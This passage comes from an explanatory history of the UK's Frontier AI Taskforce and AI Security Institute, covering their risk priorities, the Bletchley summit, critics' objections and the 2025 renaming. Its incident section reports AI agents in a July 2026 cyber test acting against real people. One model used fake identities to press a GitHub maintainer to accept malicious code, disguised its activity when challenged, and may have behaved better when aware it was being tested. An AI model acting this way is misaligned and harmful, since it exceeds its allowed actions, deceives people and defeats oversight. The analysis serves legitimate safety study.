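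Agents then improved quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of AISI's software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40 percent. AISI also used 11 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. The best success rate on these tasks rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in summer 2025. The tasks were simplified, and models were better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves on other computers and staying there. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

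AISI has also looked at whether models try to escape control, which is different from whether they can. It searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming and found none, but its method relied on the intention appearing in the models' written reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case.

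### The July 2026 test

A few months later, in July 2026, an AISI test produced much stronger evidence on the other side. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs, to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the companies' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities.

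According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. METR's agent in 2023 had failed to set up one email account. When someone challenged Mythos 5 in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

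The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice the unusual traffic until 28 July. It then stopped the tests within about an hour. This was more a failure of supervision than a full loss of control, because people could still constrain the agents once they noticed what was happening.

AISI accepted some blame. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by legitimate means. But the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. Much of AISI's report concerns its own mistakes, which makes it hard to believe that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. Some commentators had raised that possibility, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

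A better objection is that Mythos 5 may have thought the people were part of the test. AISI looked into this by replaying the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

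This weakens the excuse but doesn't rule it out, since a model can disbelieve what testers tell it, and the targets in the replays really were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for practical purposes, because a model that convinces itself that real people are fictional is dangerous whether or not the belief is sincere. In its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

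It is less clear whether the problem is getting better. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. If awareness explained it, the newer models might behave worse outside a test. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's new model, by contrast, made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, again with its cyber filters off.

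In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases before the one in AISI's test in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been falsely told that they had no internet access, so mistaking a real system for a simulated one was more understandable. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Such incidents seem to be rare, at least among those this kind of search can detect.

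### Unpredictable progress

Unpredictable progress means that AI systems gain abilities that governments and developers did not expect, or gain them sooner than expected. This makes the other three risks harder to manage, because safeguards and laws take time to prepare. In October 2023 the Taskforce expected that a handful of companies would finish training models in the first half of 2024, and that these models could bring another significant jump in abilities.

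AISI recorded that the summit included a session on unpredictable advances, but did not describe it. AISI listed the closest published result under misuse. Its researchers tested language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 60 percent. With 101 questions, chance could move the later score by roughly ten points either way, which is much less than the 55-point rise.

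The result was good evidence that progress was fast, but it did little to show that progress was unpredictable, because a steady climb from 5 to 60 percent would have been fairly easy to extrapolate. To show unpredictability, AISI would have needed to compare forecasts made in 2021 with what happened. AISI also gave no score for human experts, so readers could not tell whether 60 percent was impressive.

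AISI later added a comparison with human experts, using a new set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 percent. Models overtook them at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60 percent higher than the experts. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete doubled about every eight months, although AISI warned against treating its results as a forecast.

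Part of the unpredictability comes from the tests. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions given to one leading model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself. An evaluation can therefore miss abilities that a determined user would find later. AISI said it may generally underestimate what models can do, partly because it often lacks the access needed to train them further.

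The July 2026 incident caught AISI unprepared in this way. It had judged that the risk of giving earlier models internet access was acceptable, and admitted in its incident report that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

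## Why national security risks came first, and who objected

The Taskforce had four risk areas, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, put cyber and biological attacks first. On 12 September 2023, Baroness Harding asked him whether his team was there to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities for Britain. He told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that it was there for both, and that the order was "a sequencing challenge". He said the Taskforce would tackle national security risks "up front" while building its capacity in other areas.

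His main reason was urgency. He said that people working on frontier AI were warning of potentially large increases in cyber and biological risk, and that failing to get ahead of these risks could lead to large-scale harm. He also thought that such a new team had to focus.

Hogarth used the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack on the National Health Service to show that national security affects ordinary life. He said that cryptocurrencies had made a new kind of attack possible, and that WannaCry had caused £90 million of damage and disruption for patients at more than 80 NHS trusts. AI might also make new kinds of attack possible.

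WannaCry shows that security matters to more than spies and soldiers. It is a weaker argument for putting security first, because a biased hiring system can also harm ordinary people, without any attacker. The public also had to take the urgency largely on trust, since Hogarth did not say what was in the warnings, and the Taskforce's own early research found that AI gave novice attackers only limited help.

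AISI gave a better reason in February 2024, when it wrote that its pre-release testing would focus on "the areas where we add most value". A government tester adds most value where the work needs secret knowledge, while a university can study biased careers advice with an ordinary customer account. This is a reason to start with security even if the two kinds of harm are equally serious.

### What the summit left out

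The Bletchley summit had a narrower agenda than the Taskforce. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official introduction to the event, listed misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk the summit would focus on. The government said it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought that existing processes could deal with them better. These processes included international work at the OECD and the Council of Europe and, in the UK, the March 2023 white paper's plans for existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors.

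This division of labour was reasonable if the other processes worked. Two weeks before the summit, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, gave the Communications and Digital Select Committee reasons to doubt that they did. He said that regulating AI close to where people use it had many advantages but required well-resourced regulators with no gaps between them, which Britain did not have. The white paper also dealt mainly with the use of AI, while many of the risks came from developers' earlier decisions, and very few regulators had the power to examine developers.

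A bias that a company builds into a model can spread to every school, bank or employer that uses it. The Taskforce was one of the few public bodies promised access to those companies' models, so the regulators left to deal with bias mostly couldn't examine the models it came from.

### Harms already happening

Many critics thought the government had chosen the wrong risks. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), more than 100 civil society organisations sent Rishi Sunak an open letter two days before the summit. Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, published extracts. The signatories objected to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI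 and wrote that for millions of people the harms "are felt in the here and now".

Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, gave the example of AI that helps decide who gets hired and fired. Damini Satija of Amnesty International pointed to welfare. Sunak had just praised AI as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". Satija said he had ignored research showing that such systems discriminate and that officials often misuse them.

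Hogarth and his critics disagreed largely about how to compare a harm that was certainly happening with a worse one that might never happen, and neither side offered a method for doing so. Hogarth put more weight on severity and on how fast models were improving, while his critics emphasized the evidence, which in 2023 was much stronger for discrimination than for AI-assisted bioweapons.

But the letter unfairly treated the government's concerns as mainly existential. An AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down hospitals without threatening humanity, and ransomware was already a real threat. At the September hearing, Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute named three short-term risks: mass disinformation, disruption to jobs, and sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks. Hogarth's priorities covered cyberattacks, while the summit left disinformation and jobs to other processes.

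The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took a position between the two sides. In *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, it asked for "a more deliberate focus on near-term risks". These included discrimination and poor data protection, but also cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. The committee thought a catastrophe, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage, was unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. It called fears of human extinction exaggerated.

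Despite that criticism, the committee supported much of what the Taskforce had set out to do. It called the lack of agreed warning signs for a catastrophe an "intelligence blind spot" that needed immediate attention, and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. Its complaint was that ministers had let this work crowd out other things.

### Who was in the room

Other objections were about who was making the choices. The Taskforce's first advisory board had three national security officials, two AI researchers, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford and a family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. Harding told Hogarth that it had no ethicist and nobody from "civic society". Hogarth had praised Britain's handling of IVF, which followed a report by Mary Warnock, and Harding pointed out that Warnock "was a philosopher, not a biologist".

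Hogarth asked for patience and said he would announce more members. He also pointed to Stokes-Lampard as someone with a different point of view, because she could describe what happens when a patient arrives at the surgery having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. This was only a partial answer, because she was the only one of the seven whom Hogarth had chosen for knowledge of everyday life, and medicine is a small part of that.

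He could have given a better answer by citing the Frontier AI Taskforce's announcement, five days earlier, that the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project would help it develop social evaluations. But the founders would be doing research, and Harding was asking about the people who advised on what to research.

Meanwhile, the government was closing down broader sources of advice. Ministers disbanded the AI Council in July 2023 and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September, two days after Hogarth announced his own board. Camrose told the Lords committee that the government did this to be more agile, not because it had lost interest in responsible innovation. Even so, by the time of the summit, the most prominent group of outside advisers on AI was the one Hogarth had built around AI research and national security.

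In the open letter, the groups made a similar complaint about the summit, calling it a "closed-door event" that left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. The government had limited the summit to about 100 participants, fewer than the number of organisations that signed the letter, to keep the discussion focused. It did invite some civil society representatives, and Donelan held a roundtable with campaign groups beforehand. The groups also objected that the companies building frontier AI were helping to shape the rules for it. That objection is hard to dismiss, although testing those companies' models required their cooperation.

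Staffing probably affected which risks were chosen. When UK AISI set out its priorities in February 2024, it said it had picked risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had the skills in-house or could find a partner. A team that recruits mostly machine learning researchers and security experts will find more cyber and biological work it can do. The Lords committee asked for a "balanced cadre of advisers" to AISI, including ethicists and social scientists, and for secondments from civil society.

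### Too little about the benefits

Some witnesses worried more about how much attention danger was getting than about which dangers the government studied. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a British company that releases models for anyone to download and adapt, welcomed both the Taskforce and Hogarth's appointment. But he wanted investment across the whole industry, not just in frontier models, which "two, three or maybe four companies" in the San Francisco Bay Area were developing. In the short time the Taskforce had existed, he said, France had put €40 million into open-source AI and €500 million into grassroots work on language models.

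Brooks thought most businesses and public services would do better with small models they could inspect, adapt and run without sending their data abroad. His employer stood to gain from a policy favouring such models. His argument is still sensible, but it has little to do with whether frontier models are dangerous, since a government can both fund small models and test large ones.

Others argued that neglecting the industry would eventually weaken the safety work too. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told the Lords committee that people often learn the skills needed for AI safety by working on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a country with little AI development of its own would lose influence over international standards. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton and a supporter of safety research, said the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety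 and security risks".

The committee largely agreed. It congratulated the government on the summit, but concluded that attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and called for a more positive vision and more support for computing power, skills and university spin-outs. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the inquiry that the work was still balanced, despite the change in public rhetoric. Some evidence supported her view, including programmes to help businesses adopt AI and a £400,000 competition for ways to make AI fairer. But the competition's budget was only about 1 percent of the £35.5 million that the government had allocated to AISI for 2023–24.

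Hogarth's "sequencing" implied that work on the opportunities would come later. His team never did that work, because the split of November 2023 left it with other officials.

### Comparing the lists

The lists of priorities that the Taskforce, its department and AISI published in just over three months show how far critics were right to call the research agenda too narrow.

| Area | October 2023 (Taskforce) | November 2023 (DSIT's plan for AISI) | February 2024 (AISI) |
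|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, weapons, persuasion, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks |
| Societal harm | Societal harm | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, effects on democracy | Effects on people who use AI, and what they use it for |
| Loss of control | Loss of human control | Deception, self-copying, resisting intervention | Autonomous systems |
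| Safeguards | Not a separate area | System safety and security | Safeguards |
| Unpredictable progress | Unpredictable progress | Not a separate area | Not a separate area |

Societal harm was on all three lists, so Hogarth's team did not ignore it. The Taskforce hired Rumman Chowdhury to work on it and showed research on biased images and careers advice at Bletchley, although the summit's official scope had left bias to others. Unpredictable progress was no longer a separate area, but "minimise surprise" became part of AISI's mission.

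The research agenda kept its headings but covered less under them. In November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included disinformation under misuse. In the early research, a model had produced a highly convincing social media persona, and the researchers thought someone could turn it into thousands with little effort. By February, the misuse work covered only chemical, biological and cyber risks, and the description of societal impacts did not mention bias, which the department had named in November. AISI planned to concentrate next on how AI affects people's minds and beliefs. The AI Security Institute later defined societal impacts in much the same way, listing questions about manipulation and whether AI gives safe advice.

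### The change of scope in 2025

On 14 February 2025, a new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on the most serious risks and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security "from the start".

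Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament on the AI Security Institute, Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Security had come first since 2023, but AISI's priorities had also covered bias. The department's founding plan for AISI had included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and AISI had published a study of bias a year before the renaming. AISI had already been moving away from bias, so the announcement probably affected its daily work less than its freedom to return to the subject.

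In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also said that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". This argument has some merit, because any test for bias requires a political judgement about which differences are unfair. But AISI continued its research on political persuasion and emotional dependence, which also requires judgements about what counts as harm.

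He told Parliament that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through the same fairness competition and through work on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy). He did not say that either would test frontier models before release, so the gap Birtwistle had described in 2023 remained.

In other ways the new scope was wider. AISI set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to study fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crimes. These harms were already happening, and the Lords committee had asked for faster action on abuse images. Hogarth had told the committee in 2023 that people were adapting open image models to make such images. Loss of control stayed in scope, and Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

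On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services and science. A separate unit was responsible for the partnership, but the government now wanted a company whose models AISI tested to help the economy grow. This was unlikely to reassure those who had complained in 2023 about the industry's influence.

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed cyber misuse, safeguards and alignment among its research areas, and it was offering more than £15 million in grants for work on solutions. The trends report of December 2025 showed that societal research had continued too, but the hiring and firing decisions that Bell had raised before the summit still seemed to be outside the institute's main work.
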